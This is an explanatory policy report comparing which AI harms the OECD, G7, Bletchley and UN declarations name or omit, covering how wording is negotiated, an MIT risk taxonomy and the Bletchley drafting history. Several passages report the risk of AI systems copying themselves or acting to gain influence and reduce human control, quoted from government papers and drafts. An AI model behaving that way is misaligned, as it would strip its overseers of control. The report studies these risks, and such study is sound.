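# Which AI risks international declarations name and which they omit

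## What are these declarations, and how is their wording agreed?

International declarations on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments set out their hopes and fears for the technology without taking on any legal duty. The first dates from 2019. Since then the OECD, the G7, a series of summits and the UN General Assembly have each produced their own. Some are called recommendations, codes of conduct, compacts or resolutions, but "declaration" is used here for all of them. Nearly all list harms, and the lists differ, partly because different states were present and partly because of how diplomats agree on wording.

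### The texts in order of date

The oldest of these declarations is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, better known as the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has 38 member countries, most of them rich, and their ministers adopted the text in May 2019. It has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The OECD revised the text in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system, and again in May 2024 to add wording on disinformation and misuse, among other things.

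The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It began work on advanced AI in May 2023, as the South China Morning Post reported, and finished two companion texts that October. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* sets out eleven points. The G7's longer *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers the same points in more detail. Both address the organisations, mainly companies, that develop the most advanced systems.

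Two days after the G7 leaders endorsed those texts, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The meeting produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories mostly make promises about their own research and cooperation, but they also assign developers of the most capable models a special responsibility for safety.

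The UN General Assembly took up AI in 2024. On 21 March it adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. The United States led this resolution, which is addressed to all member states, invites companies and others to take part, and excludes military AI. On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, in which member states call on one another and on the UN system to help developing countries build and use AI. China led this resolution, which had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

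At a summit in September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025. Much of the resolution that created them, 79/325, concerns the UN's own bodies and procedures.

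### What legal force they have

None of these texts legally obliges a state to do anything about AI, but they fall short of law in different ways. The OECD's Council can issue Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding. The AI Principles are a Recommendation, which the OECD describes as a political commitment with an expectation that governments will do their best. A committee must report to the Council at intervals on how governments are putting the principles into practice.

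Governments issue a voluntary code for others to follow. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders "welcome" the two Hiroshima texts and call on developers to commit to the Code. In the Code itself, the governments promise only to develop proposals for tools to monitor whether organisations keep to it. A summit declaration like Bletchley's has no standing organisation behind it. The countries "affirm" and "resolve", and they undertook to meet again in 2024.

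A General Assembly resolution mostly does not bind states, although it looks more like law than the other declarations do. UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute, treats resolutions as recommendations, except on payments to the UN budget. It reprints a 1986 opinion in which UN lawyers held that an ordinary resolution does not bind even the states that vote for it. But every resolution is a mandate for the Secretariat, the UN's own staff, so the Assembly could create a scientific panel in 2025 and, in resolution 78/311, ask the Secretary-General for a report. A resolution can still name a harm without providing any money to address it. Resolution 78/311 asked for its report "within existing resources", and if a resolution requires new spending, the Secretary-General must first estimate the cost and the Assembly's budget committee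 must have a chance to comment.

### How states agree on the words

The drafting steps are easiest to follow at the UN because it publishes guides to them. Diplomats call the state or secretariat that writes the drafts the penholder, while UN documents usually say main sponsor or facilitator. The United States was the penholder for resolution 78/265 and China for 78/311, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on 79/325.

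The penholder circulates a zero draft, the first full version sent out for negotiation, sometimes after a shorter paper listing the intended elements. IISD's *Zero Draft Resolutions on ECOSOC, HLPF Review Available* (2026) describes a recent example outside AI, a nine-page draft on the workings of two UN bodies. The facilitators wrote it after an elements paper and two rounds of consultation. They planned to introduce it on 1 May 2026 and asked for written comments by 4 May.

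Delegations submit their changes, and the penholder can collect them in a compilation text that shows, beside each disputed word, which state wants to include or remove it. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide also meant for student simulations, gives an invented example about chocolate in which the EU and the G-77 group of developing countries want to delete the word "Swiss".

For a long text, the chair then takes delegates through it passage by passage. If nobody proposes a change, the passage is provisionally agreed. If delegates cannot settle a dispute in reasonable time, they put the words in square brackets, with any alternatives separated by a slash, and move on. At the second reading they discuss only the bracketed words, and they repeat this until no brackets are left. A strong convention discourages reopening passages already accepted.

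This gives the penholder an advantage, because a harm in the zero draft stays in if nobody objects, while adding one requires a delegation to propose it and all the others to accept it.

Much of the wording in any draft comes from earlier texts. Editors at the United Nations advise delegates who are updating an earlier resolution to start from the final adopted version, which saves time and avoids errors. Negotiators also reuse wording that states have already accepted, known as agreed language, because those states are unlikely to contest it again. For example, both UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024 contain the phrase "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems. In the American-led resolution, a long list of harms follows, including discrimination. In the later, Chinese-led resolution, the opening is the same, but the sentence ends in "potential risks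 and challenges".

In the full Assembly, states normally negotiate a draft before its sponsor formally submits it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records the American representative's statement that her country had engaged with over 120 others on resolution 78/265. The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors. When the Assembly adopted the resolution ten days later, more than 120 other states were backing the American text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

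A resolution is adopted by consensus when no state asks for a vote, even if some states dislike the text. If consensus fails, the sponsor can put either the original draft or the negotiated one to a vote, and delegations can demand separate votes on amendments or single paragraphs. Most resolutions need only a majority of those voting yes or no. According to the *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2026) from WFUNA, the federation of UN associations, 72% of resolutions in a recent session were adopted without a vote. All three AI resolutions were also adopted this way.

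A text that binds nobody draws most of its weight from the number of states behind it, so even a sponsor with a safe majority, who could insist on stronger wording, has good reason to soften it for wider support. The United Nations' *Fundamentals of Negotiation* defines compromise as reducing "your immediate ambitions" far enough that the other parties will agree to something you still consider an improvement. Sometimes compromise makes the text less clear, and the UN's editors accept that "constructive ambiguity" can be deliberate.

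### What can happen to a contested harm

A sentence's position in a resolution matters. The preamble gives the reasons in unnumbered clauses, where some imprecision is tolerable. The operative paragraphs state what the Assembly decides or requests.

Suppose a delegation proposes this operative paragraph: "Calls upon Member States to reduce the risk that AI concentrates market power in a few companies". Another delegation, whose country is home to some of these companies, objects, and the sentence goes into brackets. Unless one side gives way, the delegations have several ways to get the sentence out of brackets. The last column of the table describes the outcome with one of three terms, so that texts can be compared. A harm is *named* if the drafters state it as a risk, *mentioned* if its subject appears only as a value, a benefit or a field of use, and *absent* if its subject does not appear.

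| What the negotiators do | What remains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing | Absent |
| Soften it | "Invites Member States to consider, as appropriate, how AI could affect markets" | Mentioned: markets are there, the harm is gone |
| Move it to the preamble | "Mindful of the risk that AI concentrates market power in a few companies" | Named, but nobody has to act |
| Turn it into a benefit | "Encourages Member States to promote competitive markets, so that all can share in the benefits of AI" | Mentioned |

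Softening comes in degrees, and a milder version ("may in some cases concentrate market power") would still name the harm.

UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 has a long list of harms in its preamble. Many of its operative paragraphs deal with access, investment and help for developing countries, though some address discrimination and human rights. Resolution 78/311 encourages states "to enable fair competition in the artificial intelligence market place" but does not state what might make competition unfair. The adopted texts don't show whether stronger wording was bargained away, because they no longer contain the brackets that mark disputed wording in drafts. A text looks the same whether a state blocked mention of a harm or no state proposed it. Finding out which happened requires earlier drafts or accounts from people who were in the room.

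### Who sits at which table

The objections raised depend on which countries take part. All seven G7 countries also belong to the OECD, and neither group includes China, India or any African state. China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part at Bletchley, as did Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Only the UN General Assembly, with 193 members, includes nearly every country.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN AI Advisory Body, counted which countries were party to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. The body was an expert group whose members served in a personal capacity. Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, while 118, about three in five UN member states, were party to none. Most of the 118 were in the global South. The sample leaves out the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics,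 so these countries had not been excluded from every text on AI. The count is also a weak guide to who shaped each initiative's wording, because it shows only who was party to it.

### Words for the harms

A risk taxonomy is a list that sorts the possible harms of AI into categories. Few declarations sort them so neatly, but some terms recur. The Bletchley signatories use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some specialised systems that could be similarly dangerous. Because the UK government text ties the term to "today's most advanced models", the systems it covers change as the technology advances. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system; the Bletchley text uses the milder phrase "issues of control". Since 2023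 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study such risks, though some have since been renamed.

Harms also differ in timing. Drafters may treat a harm as already occurring, expected soon, or possible once systems become more capable.

People use "concentration of power" to mean three different things. It can mean market power, when a few companies control the models, chips or data that everyone else depends on. It can mean national advantage, when one or a few states gain an economic or military lead that others cannot close. And it can mean political control, when a leader, party or small group uses AI to take or keep control of a country without the usual checks. The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that AI development "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale" in a passage about geopolitics and the world economy, so its meaning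 is closest to national advantage and market power. The remedies also differ, because competition law can break up a company but is little use against a government that relies on AI to stay in office.

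## Which harms does each text name, and which does it leave out?

All six main declarations name bias as a harm that AI can cause, and none names military use. They differ on the nine other harms compared here. The table below compares the Bletchley Declaration, the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the OECD Principles as revised in 2024, and three UN texts: General Assembly resolutions 78/265 and 78/311, and the *Global Digital Compact*. The official record for resolution 78/265 is the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session* (2024).

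As before, a harm is *named* only if the drafters state it as a risk. A subject that appears only as a safeguard, such as human oversight, is *mentioned*. Phrases like "safe, secure and trustworthy", which recur throughout the UN resolutions, are too general to count. The UN texts refer to military AI only to exclude it from their scope, so their cells for military AI read "absent (excluded)".

| Harm | Bletchley Declaration | Hiroshima Code | OECD Principles (2024) | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 | Global Digital Compact |
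|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Privacy | Mentioned | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Named |
| Disinformation | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Named |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
| Biological and other weapons of mass harm | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
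| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent (excluded) | Absent (excluded) | Absent (excluded) |
| Jobs | Mentioned | Mentioned | Named | Named | Mentioned | Named |
| Environment | Mentioned | Named | Mentioned | Named | Mentioned | Named |
| Unequal access between countries | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Named | Named | Named |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Named |

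The Compact, in the last column, covers digital technology as a whole, and only one of its five objectives is about AI. "Named" in that column therefore often means that states named a harm from digital technology in general, including AI.

### The environment row, cell by cell

The environment row is a good example of how the coding works, because every text mentions the environment but only half treat it as a risk.

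The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, lists clean energy, biodiversity and climate alongside health, education and food security as fields in which the signatories hope to use AI "for good and for all". It does not cover the electricity or water that AI itself consumes, so the cell is marked only "mentioned".

Climate harm counts as "named" in the Hiroshima Code because under action 8, on research and investment, organisations commit to managing the risks of advanced AI systems, "including environmental and climate impacts". One passage that presents AI as the source of the harm is enough for "named". Under action 9, the G7 also asks developers to prioritise systems that address the world's greatest challenges, including the climate crisis, but that passage alone would have been another "mentioned".

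It matters where in the Code that passage stands. Action 1 covers testing, and it contains the Code's main list of risks. When developers test a system, they are to pay attention to seven:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as AI making weapons easier to develop or use
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- risks to health and safety, including from systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
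- models that copy themselves or train other models
- risks to society, individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city, field of activity or community

Environmental impact is not on the list. A developer could test for all seven without ever measuring how much power a model uses.

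The G7's Guiding Principles, the Code's shorter companion, contain neither the list of seven risks nor the passage on environmental impact. If the table used the Principles instead of the Code, the environment cell would drop to "mentioned", and weapons of mass harm, offensive cyber capabilities and self-copying models would disappear from the G7 column.

The OECD text includes "protecting natural environments" among the good outcomes that people should pursue with AI. The OECD lists environmental sustainability among the subjects it added in 2024, but it added the subject as a goal, so the table entry remains "mentioned".

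Resolution 78/265 is the hardest text to classify in this row. The UN General Assembly recognised that improper or malicious AI could undermine sustainable development "in its three dimensions – economic, social and environmental". This is a stock UN phrase, and the resolution doesn't discuss emissions, water or any other specific damage. Still, the sentence includes the environment among the things AI could harm, so the table marks it "named", though this is the weakest case for that label in the table. Resolution 78/311 contains the same phrase, but only in a passage on the progress AI might speed up, so it is marked "mentioned". The Compact is plainly "named", because states promise in it to use digital technologies for sustainability "while minimizing their negative environmental impacts".

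### Where the lists diverge

Only the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima Code name weapons of mass harm, cyberattack and loss of control, while only the three UN texts name unequal access between countries. Bletchley and Hiroshima date from 2023, concentrate on the most advanced systems, and came from limited groups of states. The UN texts date from 2024, are broader in scope, and had to pass without any member state objecting. The table cannot show which of these differences explain why the two groups name different harms.

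The Bletchley Declaration in effect divides AI risks into two groups and gives more weight to the second. The first covers the older subjects of AI ethics, such as fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, which need "to be addressed". The second concerns frontier AI and covers misuse, problems of control and the amplification of disinformation. The declaration calls everything in the first group "critically important", but it uses the phrases "especially concerned" and "serious, even catastrophic, harm" only for the second.

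The Bletchley Declaration is coded as having "named" weapons, but it does not use the word "weapon". It expresses concern about misuse and control "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The G7 Code is more specific, referring to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it is narrower on loss of control. It lists only models that copy themselves or train other models, which is one of several ways people could lose control of AI. The Bletchley Declaration refers more broadly to "alignment with human intent", meaning whether a system does what people wanted it to do.

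The OECD lists risks in its principle on accountability: harmful bias, human rights "including safety, security, and privacy", and labour and intellectual property rights. Disinformation appears in another principle. The OECD also comes close to naming loss of control when it calls for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or shut down a system that shows "undesired behaviour". But the members did not add that these safeguards might fail, so the cell for loss of control reads "mentioned". The preamble has a longer list that includes competition, inequalities and digital security. There the members state that AI "may have disparate effects" in these areas, without specifying whether the effects would be good or bad. Subjects that come up only in this way also count as "mentioned".

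Resolution 78/265 lists most of its harms in one long sentence: slower progress on the UN's development goals, wider digital divides, more inequality and bias, discrimination, less reliable information, weaker human rights including privacy, more accidents, and greater threats from malicious actors. The sentence attributes these risks to the "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI. Read literally, it excludes risks from systems that people build and use properly. The Bletchley Declaration treats the sources of risk more broadly, citing "unintended" problems and capabilities that nobody fully understands.

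Resolution 78/311 is the outlier, leaving out six harms. It repeats much of the earlier resolution's definition of trustworthy AI but stops just before the words "privacy preserving", and it doesn't mention privacy anywhere else. The harm it does name at length is the widening gap between countries, which could leave developing countries "further left behind". The resolution is about capacity-building and opens by reaffirming several earlier ones, including 78/265, so the six omissions do not mean that states had stopped worrying about those subjects.

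The texts also differ, less obviously, on jobs. The OECD text calls on governments to support workers "affected by displacement". Resolution 78/265 and the Compact, adopted six months apart, both refer to "potential negative consequences for workforces", which looks like agreed language. The long sentence on risks in 78/265 ties harms to improper use, but ordinary deployment could cause this one. The Bletchley signatories listed employment among the areas of daily life where AI is already in use, then noted that AI poses risks in those areas. That could refer to unfair hiring software as easily as to lost jobs, so the table cell reads "mentioned". The Hiroshima Code refers to workers only as people who should receive training so that they can benefit from AI.

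The Compact and the Hiroshima Code are each coded as naming seven harms. Both name bias, privacy, disinformation and the environment. The Compact also names jobs, unequal access and concentration of power, while the Code also names cyberattack, weapons of mass harm and loss of control. The Compact's section on data governance warns that collecting and processing more data, including in AI systems, may add to risks where privacy rules are weak. The Compact doesn't mention weapons. It refers to security as the "safe, secure and resilient functioning" of networks, and to control as the need for human oversight.

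### Concentration of power in the six texts

Only the Compact names concentration of power, in the sense of market power. In its principles, states agreed that fair inclusion in the digital economy "requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". That sentence covers the whole digital economy, from online shopping to cloud computing. None of the texts devoted to AI names concentration of power in any of its three senses.

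Several of the texts address market power indirectly, by encouraging competition. Resolution 78/265 is the most detailed. It encourages states to adopt policies that promote competition in AI and related technologies, and to create opportunities for small businesses and entrepreneurs. Like resolution 78/311, it does not explain what threatens competition.

The UN texts come closest to naming national advantage as a risk where they address unequal access, but those passages focus on the countries that fall behind. None of the texts discusses what the leading countries might do to others with their lead. The Compact's phrase about "technological capacity" could refer to countries as well as companies, but the Compact doesn't elaborate.

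Two passages come close to naming political control, the use of AI by a leader or small group to take or hold power. The Hiroshima Code lists threats to democratic values, and a General Assembly paragraph calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Either could apply to a government that uses AI to spy on its opponents, but neither treats the capture of power as the harm, so neither changes the coding. Threats to democratic values include disinformation, which can spoil an election without putting power into fewer hands, and the General Assembly paragraph protects the rights of individuals, whoever governs them.

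Some other cells are open to dispute. Bias counts as named in the Bletchley Declaration because "bias mitigation" implies a harm from AI, but the phrase appears in a list made up mostly of values, and a stricter coder would write "mentioned". No harm would then be named in all six texts. A more generous coder could count the OECD's override clause as naming loss of control, so Bletchley and Hiroshima would no longer be the only texts that name it. The row on military use would stay the same under either approach.

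### The MIT taxonomy behind the rows

The eleven rows come from a larger taxonomy in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built from existing classifications of AI risks. Their search for documents returned 17,288 records, of which 43 qualified, and the team added another 31 that experts had recommended. They extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents and sorted them into an existing taxonomy, changing its categories until the risks fitted. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

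| Domain | Subdomains, in shortened form | Rows in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | Bias |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems | Privacy |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | Disinformation, in part |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation | Disinformation; cyberattack; weapons of mass harm; military use, in part |
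| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | Concentration of power; unequal access; jobs; environment |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | Loss of control |

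The rows match the subdomains only loosely. Cyberattacks and weapons share a subdomain but have separate rows here, because several texts cover digital security but not weapons. Military use has no subdomain of its own. Lethal autonomous weapons come under weapons, while a race between states to deploy AI would come under competitive dynamics.

The most important split is between concentration of power and unequal access. The MIT taxonomy puts power centralization and the unfair distribution of benefits in one subdomain. A coder who kept them together could reasonably conclude that all three UN texts name power centralization, since all three name the gap between rich and poor countries. When the two are coded separately, only the Compact names power centralization. The MIT subdomain also doesn't distinguish between power concentrated in a company, a country or a ruling party.

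Slattery and colleagues also sorted the same risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm and whether it is intentional. The Bletchley Declaration's two main frontier risks, intentional misuse by humans and unintended problems of control, fit this scheme well. Across the 74 documents, 35% of the risks were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and the rest were unclear.

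Lists of AI risks written without diplomats often have gaps like those in the declarations. The documents in the repository cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 3% cover the welfare of AI systems, and 7% cover risks from many AI systems interacting. An incomplete list is therefore not in itself a sign that someone dropped a harm during negotiations. But more than three quarters of the documents include something from the socioeconomic and environmental domain, so it is harder to attribute a declaration's omissions there to researchers having ignored the whole area.

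The taxonomy has limits as a yardstick. The team included only English-language documents and has not formally tested whether outsiders would sort risks into the same categories. It also did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a trivial risk could appear among the 24 subdomains because people had listed it.

### A thousand documents, scored by a language model

Six texts are few enough to code by hand. For a wider view, the MIT researchers worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's AGORA archive contains laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. CSET reports that, in a pilot, the two groups had five language models and six human reviewers classify the same six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. The collection has since grown to over 1,000, and the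 MIT AI Risk Initiative's current results use a snapshot from 23 March 2026.

The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 subdomains, using the scale from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A 1 means that the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means that it gives the risk a few sentences at most, without any specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", means that it describes measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. A document scores above 1 only if it addresses the risk itself. For instance, a document that describes a new oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it also explains how such a board might fail. This rule is much like the distinction between "mentioned" and "named" in the table of declarations. Most of the declarations' risk sentences would probably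 score a 2.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, these five subdomains appear in the most documents:

- security weaknesses in AI systems
- governance failure
- lack of capability or robustness
- compromise of privacy
- lack of transparency

The five risks with the least coverage are AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralization, and environmental harm. The researchers suggest that a risk may get more coverage if policy debate about it is mature, or if it matches something regulators already know how to handle.

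Hung and colleagues give counts for one part of the archive, 684 documents from US federal authorities dated between January 2020 and January 2026. The table shows some of these counts.

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 |
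| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |

Power centralization comes up in about 3% of the documents, and only one gives it good coverage, even though the MIT category is broad enough to include the unfair distribution of benefits. As many documents mention environmental harm as mention AI systems pursuing their own goals, but five times as many give good coverage to the second.

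The mapping is weak evidence about international texts. Most of the documents in the archive are American and in English, and the majority of these are federal. The United States also belongs to every group that agreed to the six declarations. If the archive and the declarations neglect the same harms, American priorities may be part of the reason, so the mapping should not be treated as independent confirmation from the rest of the world.

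The researchers also found that the model tends to score risks as covered when they aren't, especially when a document is full of governance language. This may have helped push governance failure towards the top. The bias is less of a worry for power centralization, because it would make a neglected risk look better covered than it is. A systematic check of the classifications is still under way.

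Even perfect scores would not show how serious a risk is, a question the same MIT initiative put separately to 272 experts. Counts also give proposals and enacted measures equal weight, so a bill that never passed adds as much to the total of 684 federal documents as a law in force. The table of declarations has a similar flaw, since it uses "named" for both the Bletchley warning of catastrophe and a stock phrase about sustainable development.

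A harm that gets little coverage in AI documents may still be regulated. Hung and colleagues point out that AGORA usually leaves out general laws, even those that apply to AI. Finance and health care, for example, get little attention in the AI documents but are already heavily regulated. The same goes for market power. A competition authority that wanted to stop an AI company from buying its main rival would use ordinary merger law, which this kind of count would not include.

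## Why did the Bletchley Declaration single out misuse and loss of control?

Five weeks before its summit, the British government chose misuse and loss of control as the subjects. Other governments then negotiated how to describe the two risks and what to include alongside them. The evidence comes from British papers, a press report on one leaked draft, and the accounts of a few people who attended. It shows fairly clearly which words changed, but little about who wanted the changes.

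### The British papers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives had just signed a one-sentence letter comparing "the risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war (ITPro Today, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit*, 2023). In May, Sunak had also met the heads of leading AI companies. The government's statement on that meeting, reproduced in the forum discussion *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI*, listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

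The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out the scope of the summit on 25 September. It defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating physical, psychological or economic harms from AI, but narrowed the summit's scope to two kinds of risk from frontier AI. The first was misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to align with their values. Officials argued that governments urgently needed to discuss these risks together because frontier models were improving quickly and unpredictably. They acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation as wider risks but left them to other forums.

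Sunak's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, had begun talking to other countries and AI companies in early September. The scope paper may therefore reflect some of what they heard, although officials presented it as the British position.

A month later, on 25 October, the UK government published a longer discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. The Government Office for Science (2023) had prepared an annex to it between April and September, with contributions from more than 50 experts. The main paper is broader than the scope paper and sorts risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include unreliable information, disrupted labour markets and bias.

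Officials described two ways humans could lose control of AI. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might act to gain influence and reduce human control, which would require both a tendency to act this way and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. Officials wrote that experts disagreed sharply about how likely this was, and that current systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of it.

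The same paper has a passage on market power. Training a frontier model costs so much that small firms struggle to enter the market, and an early leader might pull further ahead by learning from its users' data or by using its own AI to speed up research. Officials warned that this could reduce innovation and consumer choice, and even help erode democratic norms. They put the passage outside the three main headings because they classed market concentration as a condition that could make other risks worse.

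| Harm | Scope paper, 25 September | Discussion paper, 25 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and biological threats | In focus, as misuse | Under misuse | Areas of special concern |
| Loss of control | In focus | Has its own heading | One of two causes of frontier risk |
| Misinformation and disinformation | Left to other forums | Under both societal harms and misuse | Area of special concern |
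| Bias | Left to other forums | Under societal harms | Among the issues that need "to be addressed" |
| Jobs | Left to other forums | Under societal harms | Employment appears as a field where AI is in use and poses risks |
| Market power | Absent | A condition that could worsen other risks | Absent |

British officials had written about the problem of market power in a discussion paper a week before the summit. The paper was not government policy, as its first page makes clear, and the public record does not show whether anyone proposed a sentence on market power for the declaration.

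### From the leaked draft to the final text

The best evidence on the negotiation is a draft dated 16 October. Bloomberg reporters Milligan and Deutsch (2023) saw it and, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted enough of it to compare with the final text.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | "must be" safe, trustworthy and responsible | "should be" |
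| Weight of the two causes | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of a possible catastrophe | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI that gives its developers a special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

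Misuse and control were in the draft declaration and stayed in the final version, but the negotiators changed the tone. Milligan and Deutsch quoted four passages from the draft that used the word "dangerous", and the word is missing from all four in the final version.

The change to the sentence on control matters most. The draft stated that AI systems might try to gain influence at people's expense. The discussion paper has almost the same words, so they were very probably British. The final wording refers only to a mismatch between what people intend and what a system does. That could describe a machine seeking power, but it could equally describe a trading program that behaves in a way its owners never wanted. A government that considered power-seeking machines science fiction could therefore still accept the final wording.

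In September the organisers had left false information to other forums, but in November the declaration listed disinformation as one of three areas of special concern, with cybersecurity and biotechnology. Milligan and Deutsch mentioned only cybersecurity and biotechnology when they described the draft's particular concerns. Negotiators may have added disinformation after 16 October, but the reporters did not print the whole draft, so it may already have been there.

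Officials had hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The British government released the agreed text on 1 November, the first day of the summit, so the debates at Bletchley Park came too late to shape it, although TIME later wrote that countries signed after two days of intense deliberations. The government's press release that day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still contained the phrase "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" from the October draft. Negotiators may have replaced the word "dangerous" very late, or a press officer may have been working from an old copy.

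### Who pressed for which words

The reporting attributes only a few positions to a particular government or institution. According to Milligan and Deutsch, Sunak pushed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and the word "catastrophic" stayed in the text. The European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety. It also wanted the text to fit the EU's AI legislation and to address cyberattacks and loss of control over advanced systems. So at least one other participant backed the two British categories.

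Outside organisations also had some influence. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that staff at the Carnegie Endowment, the American think tank he then led, worked behind the scenes with the British government. They argued for testing models before release and for an international panel of experts. He did not claim that Carnegie staff wrote any of the declaration's text on risk.

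AI companies helped shape the vocabulary, but this doesn't show that they chose the summit's two subjects. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with its own definition of frontier models. British officials wrote that their definition built on several that companies and civil society groups already used.

Byline Times (2023) went further and suggested that advisers with ties to effective altruism had shaped Sunak's agenda. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to preventing human extinction. The outlet named, among others, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the government's AI task force. Christiano was also one of eight experts who reviewed the discussion paper, but so was Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for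 his scepticism about AI extinction risk. Byline Times showed that people worried about extinction had access to the government. It did not connect any of them to a phrase in the declaration, and its claim that they shaped Sunak's agenda remains conjecture.

It is also unknown who objected to the word "dangerous" or to the mention of AI systems that seek influence. China, the United States, India and the companies' home governments all had conceivable reasons to object, so guessing from motive is risky.

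### How the structure helped governments agree

The declaration covers the two groups of risks in consecutive paragraphs. The first is about AI in daily life, and its wording is indirect. In the UK government's published text, signatories "welcome" international efforts and "the recognition that" human rights, fairness, privacy and other matters need attention. Most of these items are values, so the signatories didn't have to agree on who was violating them. They also affirm that addressing these issues is urgent, but they promise no new work on them.

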